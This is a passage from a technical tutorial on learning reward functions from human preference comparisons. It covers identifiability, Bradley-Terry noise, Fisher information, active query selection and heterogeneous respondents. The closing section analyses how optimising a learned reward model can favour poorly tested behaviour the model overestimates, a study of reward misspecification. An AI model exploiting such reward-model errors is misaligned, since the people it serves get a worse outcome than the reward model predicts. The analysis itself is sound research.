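| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Any change that keeps the optimal actions the same in the states they visit |
| Demonstrations by someone whose mistakes become rarer as they become more costly | Potential shaping, redistribution over next states, and the rewards of unreachable steps |

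For optimal demonstrations, the theorem also assumes that the person takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so the learner can treat an action it never sees as worse. Without this assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would again fit the demonstrations.

The result for noisy comparisons of clips leaves no free constant because its proof has the respondent compare one step with an empty clip, whose return is zero by definition. If they prefer the step onto the apple to the empty clip 95% of the time, and $\beta = 1$, the step has a reward of $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 3$. The empty clip supplies a fixed zero, which comparisons between foods lack. Christiano and colleagues' contractors never saw such a query, since they compared clips of behaviour with each other.

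If the robot will act in the environment where it learned, most of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which can fail where outcomes depend on chance.

More of the ambiguity matters when the environment changes. In a new orchard where the apple falls 90% of the time, shaking the branch is worth 2.7 on average under the rewards of 3 and 0, but −5.3 under the rewards of −7 and 10. Demonstrations in the old orchard fit both, so a robot that learned from them might refuse to shake the branch. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits such data can assign an action any expected value wherever that action's outcome probabilities have changed. Comparisons of actual outcomes avoid this problem because the respondent sees whether the apple fell.

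The learner could also rule out redistribution by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action. In the orchard, this would be a substantive assumption about the person, who cares whether the apple falls. Using data from several environments is safer. If the learner knew the average reward of shaking the branch in each orchard, it could solve two equations for the two unknown rewards and recover 3 and 0.

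### A constant that decides when to stop

Many experiments use clips of equal length, which leaves the constant free. The wrong constant can change which policies are optimal when episodes can end at different times. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) analyze this problem in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They call an answer model identifiable if unlimited answers always lead to a reward function with the right set of optimal policies, which is a weaker requirement than recovering the reward function itself.

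Suppose an episode ends when the robot reaches the apple or after 10 steps, whichever comes first. The person dislikes waiting, so each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the apple adds 3. Without discounting, a robot that reaches the apple in $n$ steps has a return of $3 - n$. The shortest route takes two steps, so the best return is 1.

Let the reward model add a constant $c$ to every step. A clip of $k$ steps gains $kc$ whatever it shows, and the constant cancels in any comparison of two $k$-step clips:

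$$\big[G(A) + kc\big] - \big[G(B) + kc\big] = G(A) - G(B).$$

With $c = 2$ the reward for an ordinary step rises from −1 to +1:

| | True reward | Reward with $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step clip that ends at the apple | 1 | 5 |
| Two-step clip that goes in a circle | −2 | 2 |
| Predicted preference for the apple clip | 95% | 95% |
| Whole episode, apple on step 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Whole episode, apple on step 10 | −7 | 13 |

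The two reward functions predict the same answers to every comparison of equal-length clips, yet they have different optimal policies. An episode that reaches the apple in $n$ steps returns $3 + n(c-1)$ under the shifted reward, so the robot should hurry if $c$ is below 1 and circle until the last moment if $c$ is above 1. With $c = 2$, circling has a true regret of 8. More answers to such comparisons would not show which reward is correct, and neither would a lower prediction error.

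A single comparison between episodes of unequal length would do much to distinguish the true reward from the shifted one. Under the true reward, the respondent chooses the 2-step episode over the 10-step one 99.97% of the time, compared with 0.03% under the shifted reward. A designer can also prevent the problem by making every episode last 10 steps, since the constant then adds $10c$ to every policy's return. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may be part of the reason researchers so often fix episode length. In their grid worlds, where episodes could end early, the standard model performed very poorly without a workaround, with both simulated and human answers.

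In a discounted task that never ends, the constant is harmless because it is a form of potential shaping. If every state has the potential $k$, shaping adds $(\gamma - 1)k$ to each step, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $k = -10$ it adds 1. An end state must have a potential of 0, so this argument fails if episodes can end. Researchers had found a similar problem in imitation learning, which trains a policy to match demonstrations. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), learned rewards that are always positive favour staying alive, and rewards that are always negative favour ending the episode early.

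One-step clips, which are usual for language models, also don't reveal the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose the robot can have the corn now, worth 2, or the apple one step later, worth 3. It should wait only if $3\gamma > 2$, or $\gamma > 2/3$. Comparing one-step clips can show that the apple is worth 1 more than the corn, but the discount factor doesn't affect the answers, so the designer has to supply it.

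Knox and colleagues propose a different answer model, in which people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of optimal behaviour. They prove that this model is identifiable in their sense, with or without noise. In the apple example, the true reward gives the direct clip a regret of 0 and the circling clip a regret of 2, since the robot has spent two steps and is back where it started. The shifted reward gives the circling clip a regret of 0 and the direct clip a regret of 8. The predicted preference for the direct clip therefore falls from 88% to 0.03%, so equal-length clips are enough to expose the wrong constant. This only helps if respondents do judge clips by regret, which requires them to recognise optimal behaviour.

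### Why inconsistent answers can help

In regression, noise only makes estimation harder. With comparisons, however, a respondent who never makes a mistake can reveal less about the reward than an inconsistent one would.

Knox and colleagues show this with a choice between a safe action, worth 0, and a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a prize the other half. If the prize is 11, the gamble has an expected reward of 0.5 and the robot should take it, but if the prize is 9, the expected reward is −0.5 and the robot should choose the safe action. A perfectly consistent person who compares outcomes will always prefer winning to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9. Their answers reveal only the order of the outcomes, so they can't determine the best action, which depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes.

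Under the Bradley-Terry model, a learner can infer the sizes of the reward gaps from how often answers are inconsistent. With $\beta = 1$, a person would choose the safe outcome over a prize of 11 about 17 times in a million, and over a prize of 9 about 123 times in a million. The prize is therefore identifiable, but a learner would need an enormous number of answers to detect the difference. A much less reliable respondent, with $\beta = 0.1$, would choose a prize of 11 over the safe outcome 75.0% of the time and a prize of 9 71.1% of the time, a difference that would show up within several hundred answers. The learner does not need to know $\beta$, because the ratio of the gap above the safe outcome to the gap below it is 1.1 or 0.9 whatever the value of $\beta$.

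All of this depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap grows, in the way the model assumes. If the respondent instead gets 10% of comparisons wrong however large the gap is, every comparison comes out 90 to 10. The Bradley-Terry fit then places the prize as far above the safe outcome as the loss is below it, and the gamble seems to break even whether the prize is 9 or 11. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not reveal magnitudes either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that even exact comparison probabilities cannot, on their own, separate reward from attention and default choices.

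Asking a consistent respondent about the gamble itself can reveal magnitudes, as Chajewska's program did with its lotteries. If a person would take the gamble over the safe action, the prize exceeds 10. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noiseless comparisons between lotteries over whole episodes determine the reward except for positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable steps. None of these affects which policy is best from the start in the same environment. When the noise model is uncertain, it is therefore probably worth asking some questions about gambles, although people may find them harder to answer.

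### When respondents differ

A learner that pools many people's answers has more to identify, because rewards vary from person to person. Suppose 60% of people value the apple 10 more than the corn, and the other 40% value the corn 10 more. The apple wins about 60% of comparisons and is worth 2 more on average. If the corn lovers instead value the corn 20 more, the apple still wins about 60%, but the corn is now worth 2 more on average. The answer curve flattens out for large gaps, so the win rate barely changes with how strongly people feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that one can construct populations with identical expected win rates but different total welfare.

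Pairwise answers also fail to show which tastes go together. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a population in which the rewards of $n$ options follow a joint normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each respondent draws a set of rewards from this distribution and picks the option with the highest reward. Adding the same amount to all of a person's rewards, or multiplying everyone's rewards by the same positive number, never changes a choice. The paper therefore requires each person's rewards to sum to zero and fixes the total variance at $n$. It also assumes that the rewards have no other exact linear relation.

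Even then, for three or more options, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce the same pairwise probabilities. This is plausible for three options because the normalised model has four unknowns, two means and two covariance parameters, but the three pairs give only three numbers. Each number is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation of the difference in rewards.

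If the apple, the pear and the corn have the same average reward, every pairwise comparison comes out 50 to 50, however people's tastes for them are correlated. If those tastes are independent and vary equally, each food wins a third of best-of-three choices. If instead almost everyone who likes apples likes pears about equally well, the people who prefer fruit are split between the apple and the pear, so the corn wins about half the time and each fruit about a quarter. Best-of-three choices can therefore distinguish the two populations, while no number of pairwise comparisons could.

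Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three choices identify all the means and covariances under these assumptions. For each set of three options, they first recover how often every full ranking occurs:

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(j \succ k) - P(j \text{ is the best of the three}).$$

The subtraction works because $j$ beats $k$ either when $j$ is the best of the three or when $i$ comes first and $j$ second. The ranking frequencies determine the means and covariances for those three options up to scale, and overlapping sets of three fix a common scale for all $n$ options. A robot can use the correlations for personalisation, inferring from one person's choice of the apple over the corn that this person would probably like the pear too. The theorem covers normally distributed rewards, so a population with sharply separate groups would need its own analysis.

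A different extra question can recover how much opinions about a single option vary. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise preferences cannot identify both the mean and the spread of a normally distributed reward, but that adding judgments against two fixed thresholds can. If 84% of people put the apple above 2 and 50% put it above 3, its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 1. This brings back something close to a rating scale, so people must again use the thresholds consistently.

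Even a single respondent may care about several things. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the respondent say that two options are incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer. In their model, a sufficiently varied set of these answers identifies the sum of the objectives. With two objectives, the learner can also separate them, but it cannot tell which is speed and which is safety, or how much they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers. The learner can still find the policy that is best for the sum, but if the respondent later decides that safety should count for more, the learner may not know which of its estimated objectives to give more weight.

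## Why is it hard to know how much a query will tell before the reward is known?

Even where unlimited answers would determine everything that matters about the reward, a learner can usually get only a few hundred. It should choose the most informative queries, so it has to work out how much it would learn from an answer before asking for it. This is a short calculation in the simplest kind of regression, but with comparisons it depends on the reward that the learner is trying to find.

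### Planning ahead in regression

Suppose a label is a weighted sum of the input's features plus noise, $y = \theta^\top x + \varepsilon$, where the noise is normal with a known variance $s^2$. The learner doesn't know the weights $\theta$, and its uncertainty about them is a normal distribution with covariance matrix $S$. A label for the input $x$ changes the covariance to

$$S - \frac{S x x^\top S}{s^2 + x^\top S x},$$

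which reduces the learner's uncertainty by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\Big(1 + \frac{x^\top S x}{s^2}\Big) \text{ bits}.$$

The term $x^\top S x$ is the variance of the learner's prediction at $x$. Neither formula contains the true weights or the label.

Suppose the robot asks its owner to rate foods, and each rating has a noise variance of 1. The robot's uncertainty about the reward has a variance of 4 for the apple and 1 for the cherry. Rating the apple gives $\tfrac12\log_2 5 = 1.16$ bits and rating the cherry gives 0.5 bits, so the robot asks about the apple first. Whatever the rating is, the apple's variance falls to 0.8, and a second apple rating would give 0.42 bits. The robot therefore asks about the cherry second and the apple again third. It can work out this order before its owner rates anything.

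The same holds for kernel regression, a more flexible method that doesn't assume a weighted sum. Its uncertainty at a point depends on where the earlier observations were but not on their values, as the formula in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) shows. This is no longer true if the learner also has to estimate the noise variance, because widely scattered ratings would then make it less certain of everything.

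### The information in one comparison

*Fisher information* measures how sharply an answer's probability responds to the unknown parameter. Its definition is the expected square of the slope of the log-likelihood. For one Bradley-Terry comparison with reward gap $d$, let $p = \sigma(d)$ be the probability of the first option, and let $c$ be 1 if the respondent picks it and 0 otherwise. The slope is

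$$\frac{\partial}{\partial d}\Big[c\log\sigma(d) + (1-c)\log\sigma(-d)\Big] = c - p.$$

This equals $1-p$ with probability $p$, and $-p$ with probability $1-p$, so the expected square is

$$I(d) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Independent answers add their information. With many of them, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. When the apple beat the corn 75 times in 100, for example, the estimated gap of 1.10 had a standard error of about 0.23. The number of comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.2 varies enormously with the gap:

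| True reward gap | Probability of the better option | Fisher information | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.0099 | about 2,500 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | about 550,000 |

The noise in a comparison depends on the reward gap the learner is trying to estimate, whereas the noise in the rating schedule had one known size. Near a given gap, a comparison is about as informative as a numerical rating of the gap with noise variance $1/[p(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability that the first option is preferred. That variance is 4 for an even pair and 101 for a 99% favourite. A learner that plans 100 comparisons because it expects an even pair will therefore estimate the gap poorly if the true probability is 99%. It can expect one answer against the favourite, and there is a 37% chance that it gets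 none, in which case there is no finite estimate.

The table might suggest always comparing options of nearly equal reward. That is right for measuring one gap, but a learner usually wants the weights behind many gaps, and two nearly identical options reveal little about any weight. Suppose the unknown is $\eta$, how much the person dislikes each minute of waiting, and a query offers two routes to the same food that differ by $\Delta$ minutes. The gap is $\eta\Delta$, and the information about $\eta$ is

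$$\Delta^2\, p(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(\eta\Delta).$$

A bigger difference in minutes raises the first factor and lowers the second. Their product is largest when the gap is about 2.4, which means the person picks the faster route 92% of the time. The best query therefore compares routes that differ by 8 minutes if $\eta$ is 0.3, but by only 48 seconds if $\eta$ is 3. A robot that guesses 0.3 when the truth is 3 will keep asking about routes that differ by 8 minutes, get the same answer every time, and learn only that $\eta$ isn't small.

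Logistic classification has the same difficulty, since learning from comparisons is logistic regression on feature differences. For example, a trial that measures how a drug's effect depends on the dose needs doses at which some patients respond and others don't, and nobody knows before the trial which doses those are. In 1953 the statistician Herman Chernoff used the term "locally optimal" for designs that are best for one guessed value of the parameter. Most nonlinear regression also needs such guesses to choose a design, so the problem distinguishes reward learning from linear regression with constant noise, but not from regression in general.

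### Bounds that grow exponentially

The factor $p(1-p)$ also explains an alarming feature of the theory. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to the step from preferences to rewards. An error in a predicted preference probability corresponds to an error in reward of roughly

$$|\hat r - r| \approx \frac{|\hat P - P|}{p(1-p)}.$$

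Probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% differ by less than a thousandth, but they correspond to reward gaps of 6.9 and 9.2. The factor $1/[p(1-p)]$ equals $e^d + 2 + e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the reward gap, so its largest value grows exponentially with the range of rewards, $R$. For rewards between −5 and 5, Kayal and colleagues put the factor at about 4 for an even pair and more than 22,028 for the most lopsided one. Chen and colleagues point out that lopsided pairs are common with language models, where one reply may beat another almost every time, for instance when a question has a single correct answer.

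The remedy is to keep the compared options close in reward. Some training methods compare a reply from the current policy with one from the original model. As the policy improves, its reply wins nearly every time, even if it is still far from the best, and the comparisons no longer help improve it. In Chen and colleagues' own test, the win rate against the original model rose from 87% to 89% in the last round for a policy trained this way, and from 87% to 91% for one trained on pairs of its own replies.

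The SE-POPO algorithm works in intervals. During each interval, the policy being trained supplies one reply in each pair and a fixed older policy supplies the other. The trained policy then becomes the fixed policy for the next interval. The algorithm also favours replies that might beat the older policy's, rather than replies whose reward might be very high. When the older policy is poor, an interval may not find the best replies, but it raises the reward by a constant amount. After about $R$ intervals, the gaps are small enough for the comparisons to be informative.

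The number of comparisons needed then grows as $R^7$ instead of exponentially. The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among those the learner considers and that preference probabilities are linear in known features, though an appendix relaxes the second assumption. The result settles an open question, since an earlier group had conjectured that exponential growth might be unavoidable. It is less useful for planning how many comparisons to collect because, leaving constants aside, $R^7$ is smaller than $e^R$ only when $R$ exceeds about 21. At that range, the worst option would beat the best less than once in a billion comparisons.

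Kayal and colleagues remove the factor by eliminating options. In each round, their algorithm queries the pairs whose preference is most uncertain, then drops options unlikely to be the best. The remaining options are increasingly close to the best one, and so to each other. They prove that regret grows at the same rate as with numerical ratings. They measure regret by how often the respondent would prefer the best option to the chosen one, which compresses large losses. An option 3 below the best loses 0.45, and an option 10 below loses 0.50. Converting the bound back to reward, over a range of 10, multiplies it by at most 20, far less than 22,028. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that uses preference-based regret to avoid the exponential term.

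These results are possible because finding the best option doesn't require measuring large gaps exactly. A few answers are enough to show that a bad option is bad. But the learner can't tell at the start which pairs are close, so it has to ask less informative queries first to find the informative ones.

### Averaging over the learner's belief

A learner that doesn't know the gap can still hold a probability distribution over reward functions and average over it. The *expected information gain* of a query is how much the learner expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward, in bits. Uncertainty here is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th possibility. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin, 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and 0 when the outcome is certain.

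Write $P(r)$ for the learner's current belief and $P(c \mid r, q)$ for the answer model's probability of answer $c$ to query $q$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{gain}(q) &= H(r) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(r \mid c, q)\big] \\
&= \sum_{r,\,c} P(r)\,P(c \mid r, q)\,\log_2 \frac{P(r \mid c, q)}{P(r)} \\
&= \sum_{r,\,c} P(r)\,P(c \mid r, q)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid r, q)}{P(c \mid q)} \\
&= H(c \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(c \mid r, q)\big].
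\end{aligned}
$$

The third line follows from Bayes' rule. The first term of the last line, the predictive entropy, is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward, because the respondent is inconsistent. The gain is large when the learner can't predict the answer but each candidate reward function gives one answer a high probability. This form is also easy to compute, since a comparison has only two answers while the reward may have thousands of parameters.

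In linear regression with constant noise, the second term is the same for every input, so the learner only has to find the input with the most uncertain prediction. The difference between the two terms is then the formula for the rating schedule. With comparisons, both terms change from query to query.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two reward functions, one for a person who prefers apples and one for a person who prefers corn. The first two rows of the table compare two queries. The last two rows change the robot's assumptions but not the question.

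| Query and assumptions | Chance of the first option under each reward function | Predictive entropy | Average answer entropy | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, or an identical apple | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Apple or corn | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| Apple or corn, reward scale doubled | 0.988 and 0.012 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 bits |
| Apple or corn, belief 90 to 10 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 bits |

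Doubling the scale raises the gaps from 2.2 to 4.4, which makes the imagined respondent more consistent and the question seem more informative, even though the real respondent hasn't changed. Assuming a respondent twice as reliable would have the same effect. The calculated number of bits therefore depends as much on the prior and the answer model as on the query.

The learner may also become confident of something false. Suppose the person is indifferent between apples and corn, a possibility the robot has ruled out. Under the assumptions of the second row, each answer multiplies the odds on one of the two reward functions by 9. After ten answers, there is a 75% chance that one food has been chosen at least two more times than the other. The robot is then at least 98.8% sure of a strong preference that doesn't exist, and it calculates that it has gained almost one bit of information.

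Once the learner's belief about the gap is narrow, with a variance of $v$, the expected gain is approximately

$$\frac{v\,p(1-p)}{2\ln 2} \text{ bits},$$

so Fisher information returns as one of two factors. A query has to concern a gap that the learner is unsure about, and the respondent's answers have to be sensitive to it. A choice between identical apples has the highest possible Fisher information and a $v$ of zero.

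### Removing volume

An earlier criterion for choosing robot queries measured only how hard the answer is for the learner to predict, ignoring how much of that difficulty comes from the respondent's own inconsistency. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used it in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* to learn how a person would like a car to drive among other vehicles. Their program constructs new pairs of trajectories that the car could physically follow, rather than picking from recorded clips. It keeps a probability distribution over the weights of the reward function and looks for the pair that will remove the most volume from that distribution. In driving simulations, it reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their queries or didn't construct them, and Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on the number of rounds it needs.

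To see what volume means here, multiply the weight of each reward function by the probability it gave to the answer, and don't rescale. The total weight falls from 1 to $P(c \mid q)$, and the missing part is the volume removed. On average the query removes

$$\sum_c P(c \mid q)\big[1 - P(c \mid q)\big] = 1 - \sum_c P(c \mid q)^2.$$

For two options this is largest, at one half, when the learner considers the answers equally likely. The formula does not depend on why they are equally likely. If the person picks the apple over the corn, the weights of the two reward functions fall from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.45 and 0.05. Half the volume is gone, and rescaling gives 0.9 and 0.1. If the person picks one of two identical apples, both weights fall to 0.25. Half the volume is gone again, but rescaling gives 0.5 and 0.5, the same weights as before the question.

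Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions* that this failure is general, because comparing any trajectory with itself is always a global optimum of volume removal. They conclude that the method had worked in practice because the search was imperfect. The objective has many local optima, and a search that stops at one may find a more useful query than the global optimum.

Less extreme queries can still be very hard to answer. Suppose a robot's model treats a person's preferred reaching speed as equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal may lead the robot to ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. An error-free answer would rule out half the range, but people can't see the difference between those two speeds.

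Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with expected information gain, estimated from samples of the belief. A query that compares two identical trajectories then gets the lowest possible score, and the computation is of the same order. They tested both criteria on 100 simulated people with random reward functions, in four tasks that included driving and a robot arm that reaches among obstacles. Learning was faster with information gain in all four. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to information gain queries than to volume removal queries, and slightly fewer than to random queries. Adding an "about equal" option improved results with both criteria, partly because comparing identical trajectories is then no longer an optimal query under volume removal.

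The user study had 15 participants for two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by information gain and 15 by volume removal, without knowing which were which. After each question, they rated how easy it had been to choose, from 1 to 7. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks ($p < 0.005$). Volume removal more often gave them pairs they couldn't tell apart, and the difference was significant in driving ($p < 0.05$) and tossing ($p < 0.005$). In these two tasks, participants then watched the best behaviour under each learned reward function and preferred the behaviour from information gain ($p < 0.05$).

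The last result matters most, because easy questions would be little use if the robot learned less from them. But the samples are small, and the participants had first ranked the task's features, which encouraged consistent answers. A robot in ordinary use would probably get noisier answers. Bıyık and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot's judgment of which questions are easy is only as good as its model of the person.

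The advice to ask easy questions and the advice to compare options that are close in reward apply to different stages of learning. At first the robot doesn't know whether the person prefers apples or corn, so it learns a lot from a question that either kind of person would answer without hesitation. Later it knows which one the person prefers and has to learn how strongly, which an unhesitating answer doesn't reveal.

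### Choosing among candidate reward functions

A system can also use expected information gain to select queries that offer a designer several candidate reward functions. Mindermann and colleagues illustrate this with a program that buys plane tickets for Alice, who would pay \$5 to avoid a layover and \$3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts its reward function until it picks a \$7 nonstop flight, the best ticket on a practice list. But the program never wrongly picked an overnight flight, so she forgot to penalise them, and it buys the wrong ticket from a new list.

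An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's finished reward function only as evidence that the \$7 flight was the best on the practice list. This makes the program appropriately cautious but doesn't show how she feels about overnight flights. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore layovers. One would buy a \$6 overnight flight and the other an \$8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the \$7 one, and her choice of the \$8 flight shows that she minds flying at night.

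Small queries help because they reveal preferences among options that are not the best. When a perfectly reliable designer picks the best of four candidate reward functions, there are four possible answers, so the choice provides at most 2 bits. Pairwise choices can eventually reveal the full order of the four, which has 24 possibilities, or about 4.6 bits.

Searching for the best query takes a lot of computation, since 100 candidates form about 75 million sets of five. Mindermann and colleagues build each set one candidate at a time, always adding the one that raises the expected gain most, which takes about 500 evaluations. In their tests, this did as well as the best of 10,000 random sets. They also tried queries in which the designer sets the weights of one or a few features and the program fixes the rest at values chosen to make the answer informative.

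The tests used flights described by 20 features and a small grid world with 20 hot or cold objects, and measured regret in environments the program hadn't seen. Small queries, even random ones, led to lower regret than full inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Selected queries did substantially better than random ones, and their advantage grew over time because a random query rarely reduces the little uncertainty that remains. However, the expected gains were correct only because the simulated designer followed exactly the answer model that the program used to score its queries, which a real person wouldn't do.

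### When a less reliable respondent tells more

A learner may be able to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, study a learner with several respondents, who share one reward function but differ in their reliability $\beta$. One might expect the most reliable respondent to be the best choice every time. But mistakes can reveal how large a gap is, as the earlier example of the gamble showed, and the Fisher information makes it possible to say which respondent reveals most:

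$$I(d) = \beta^2\, p(1-p), \qquad p = \sigma(\beta d).$$

This has the same form as the formula for waiting times, and its maximum is again where $\beta d$ is about 2.4. For a gap of 4, the best reliability is therefore $\beta = 0.6$, and estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 900 answers. It would take about 1,400 answers from a respondent with $\beta = 1$, and about 14 million from one with $\beta = 4$, who almost never makes a mistake.

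The order reverses if the robot knows that the gap is either 4 or −4 and only needs to learn which. One answer from the respondent with $\beta = 4$ then gives almost one bit, compared with 0.59 bits from the respondent with $\beta = 0.6$. Barnett and colleagues find the same pattern for normally distributed beliefs. A reliable respondent is better when the belief is broad or centred on zero, and a less reliable one can be better when the belief is narrow and lies mostly on one side of zero.

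They tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations. The reward function had three weights, for cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness, and the learner could choose among 21 respondents with reliabilities from 0 to 4. For each of 100 random comparisons, it asked the respondent whose answer it expected would bring its belief closest to the truth. Over 100 runs, this method did better than always asking the most reliable respondent, choosing at random, or always using $\beta = 1$. The learner began with reliable respondents and moved to less reliable ones as its belief narrowed.

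The result assumes that the learner knew each person's reliability in advance, and that each person's mistakes became rarer at exactly the assumed rate as the gap in reward between the options grew. Both assumptions are hard to meet with real people. Mistakes that annotators make because they are tired or misread the instructions don't show how large the gap is. A company that hired careless annotators because of this result would probably learn less.

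### One question at a time

All these methods are greedy: they pick the query that looks best now and ignore what they might ask next. Finding the best sequence of queries is too hard to compute in general. Choosing greedily by information gain does avoid the problem in Boutilier's ring of outcomes, where the program asked nothing because no single question could change the decision. A query has zero expected information gain only if every reward function still under consideration gives the same answer probabilities, and later answers can't make such a query useful.

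But greedily choosing the most informative next question can yield less information overall. Suppose a person may or may not like apples and may or may not like pears, with all four combinations equally likely. The robot can ask two more questions. It can ask about either fruit, which the person answers wrongly 5% of the time, or offer a salad of both, which they answer without error, accepting only if they like both. The salad question gives an expected 0.81 bits and each fruit question 0.71, so a greedy robot offers the salad first. Asking about either fruit next brings the expected total to 1.30 bits, whereas asking about the two fruits separately would have given 1.43.

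Bıyık and colleagues prove a limit on such losses. A greedy sequence gains at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the information in the best sequence if it is $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as long. With the same number of questions, greedy choice gains at least 63% of that information, and it may need 4.6 times as many to guarantee 99%. The proof treats information as a property of a set of queries, so it covers comparison with the best fixed list, but not obviously with the best plan that chooses each query based on earlier answers.

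The same limitation affects their stopping rule, which is to keep asking as long as some query's expected gain exceeds its cost, both in bits. At the earlier belief of 90 to 10, "apple or corn?" is worth 0.21 bits, so if each question costs 0.22, a robot following the rule stops. But there is an 18% chance of a surprising answer, which would bring the belief back to 50 to 50 and make a second question worth 0.53 bits. A robot that asks once, and asks again only if surprised, would gain 0.31 bits on average at an average cost of 0.26. The rule is correct when the alternative to stopping is a fixed list of further questions, but here it stops too early. It also requires someone to set the cost of a question in bits, a problem that Chajewska and colleagues avoided by valuing each question by the expected improvement in the decision.

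Asking one question at a time is also slow. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh note that active querying takes computing time and makes it hard to collect answers in parallel, and they propose choosing queries in batches. The queries in a batch can't depend on each other's answers. That wouldn't matter in the rating schedule, because the robot knew from the start that it would ask about the apple, the cherry and the apple again. With comparisons, the first few answers show which gaps are small enough to be worth measuring, so a batch of twenty chosen at the outset will probably include several queries that the third answer would have made pointless.

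## Why can a reward model that predicts answers well still lead to a bad policy?

Low error on new inputs from the same source as the training data is enough in regression, but a policy's behaviour comes from maximising the predicted return instead. The behaviour with the highest prediction may be good, or the reward model may overestimate it. Large overestimates mostly concern behaviour that the respondent has rarely compared with anything, so optimisation tends to favour behaviour on which the reward model has been tested least. The damage depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the queried behaviours represent those that the optimised policy will produce.

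### Twenty kinds of berry

Suppose the robot has asked "apple or corn?" 1,000 times, and that the apple is again worth 3 to the person and the corn 2. There are also 20 kinds of wild berry, each worth 0, and the robot has compared each kind with the corn once. A berry is 2 units worse than the corn, so it wins its only comparison with probability $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. The chance that at least one berry wins is

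$$1 - (1 - 0.119)^{20} \approx 0.92.$$

With no bound on the rewards, maximum likelihood estimates the berry's reward as infinitely higher than the corn's, because the berry was preferred to the corn and no answer contradicts that ranking. The robot therefore brings the berry instead of the apple, for a regret of 3.

The same reward model predicts answers well. If new queries come from the same source, 98% of them compare the apple with the corn, and the predicted probabilities are off by about 1.5 percentage points on average. Another million of these comparisons would cut that average to about 0.04 points, but the robot would still bring the berry. The number of poorly tested options matters much more. The chance that a berry wrongly ranks first is 12% with one kind of berry, 47% with five, and almost 100% with a hundred.

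Some tests would expose the problem. For example, the log-likelihood of new answers falls to negative infinity if one of them contradicts an infinite estimate. A penalty on large rewards keeps the estimates finite, but the robot may still choose wrongly. If the learner's prior for each berry's gap to the corn is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the most probable gap after one win is 1.6, which exceeds the apple's lead of 1, so the robot still brings a berry. With a standard deviation of 1, the most probable gap is 0.4, and the robot brings the apple.

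In general, let $G$ be the true return, $\hat G$ the return that the reward model predicts, $\pi^*$ the best policy and $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises $\hat G$. Since $\hat G(\hat\pi) \ge \hat G(\pi^*)$,

$$\underbrace{G(\pi^*) - G(\hat\pi)}_{\text{regret}} \;\le\; \underbrace{G(\pi^*) - \hat G(\pi^*)}_{\text{underestimate of the best policy}} + \underbrace{\hat G(\hat\pi) - G(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimate of the chosen policy}}.$$

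The robot estimates the apple's return almost perfectly, so all of its regret comes from overestimating the berry's return, which more data on the apple can't correct.

A reward model trained on numerical ratings instead of comparisons can also mislead a policy that reaches situations nobody has rated. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) used ordinary regression to fit a reward function to the true rewards for steps taken by an expert policy. The fitted function closely matched the true rewards on steps like those in the training data. In a changed environment, it gave very different values and would have sent an agent to an object that destroyed its goal.

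### Subtracting the uncertainty

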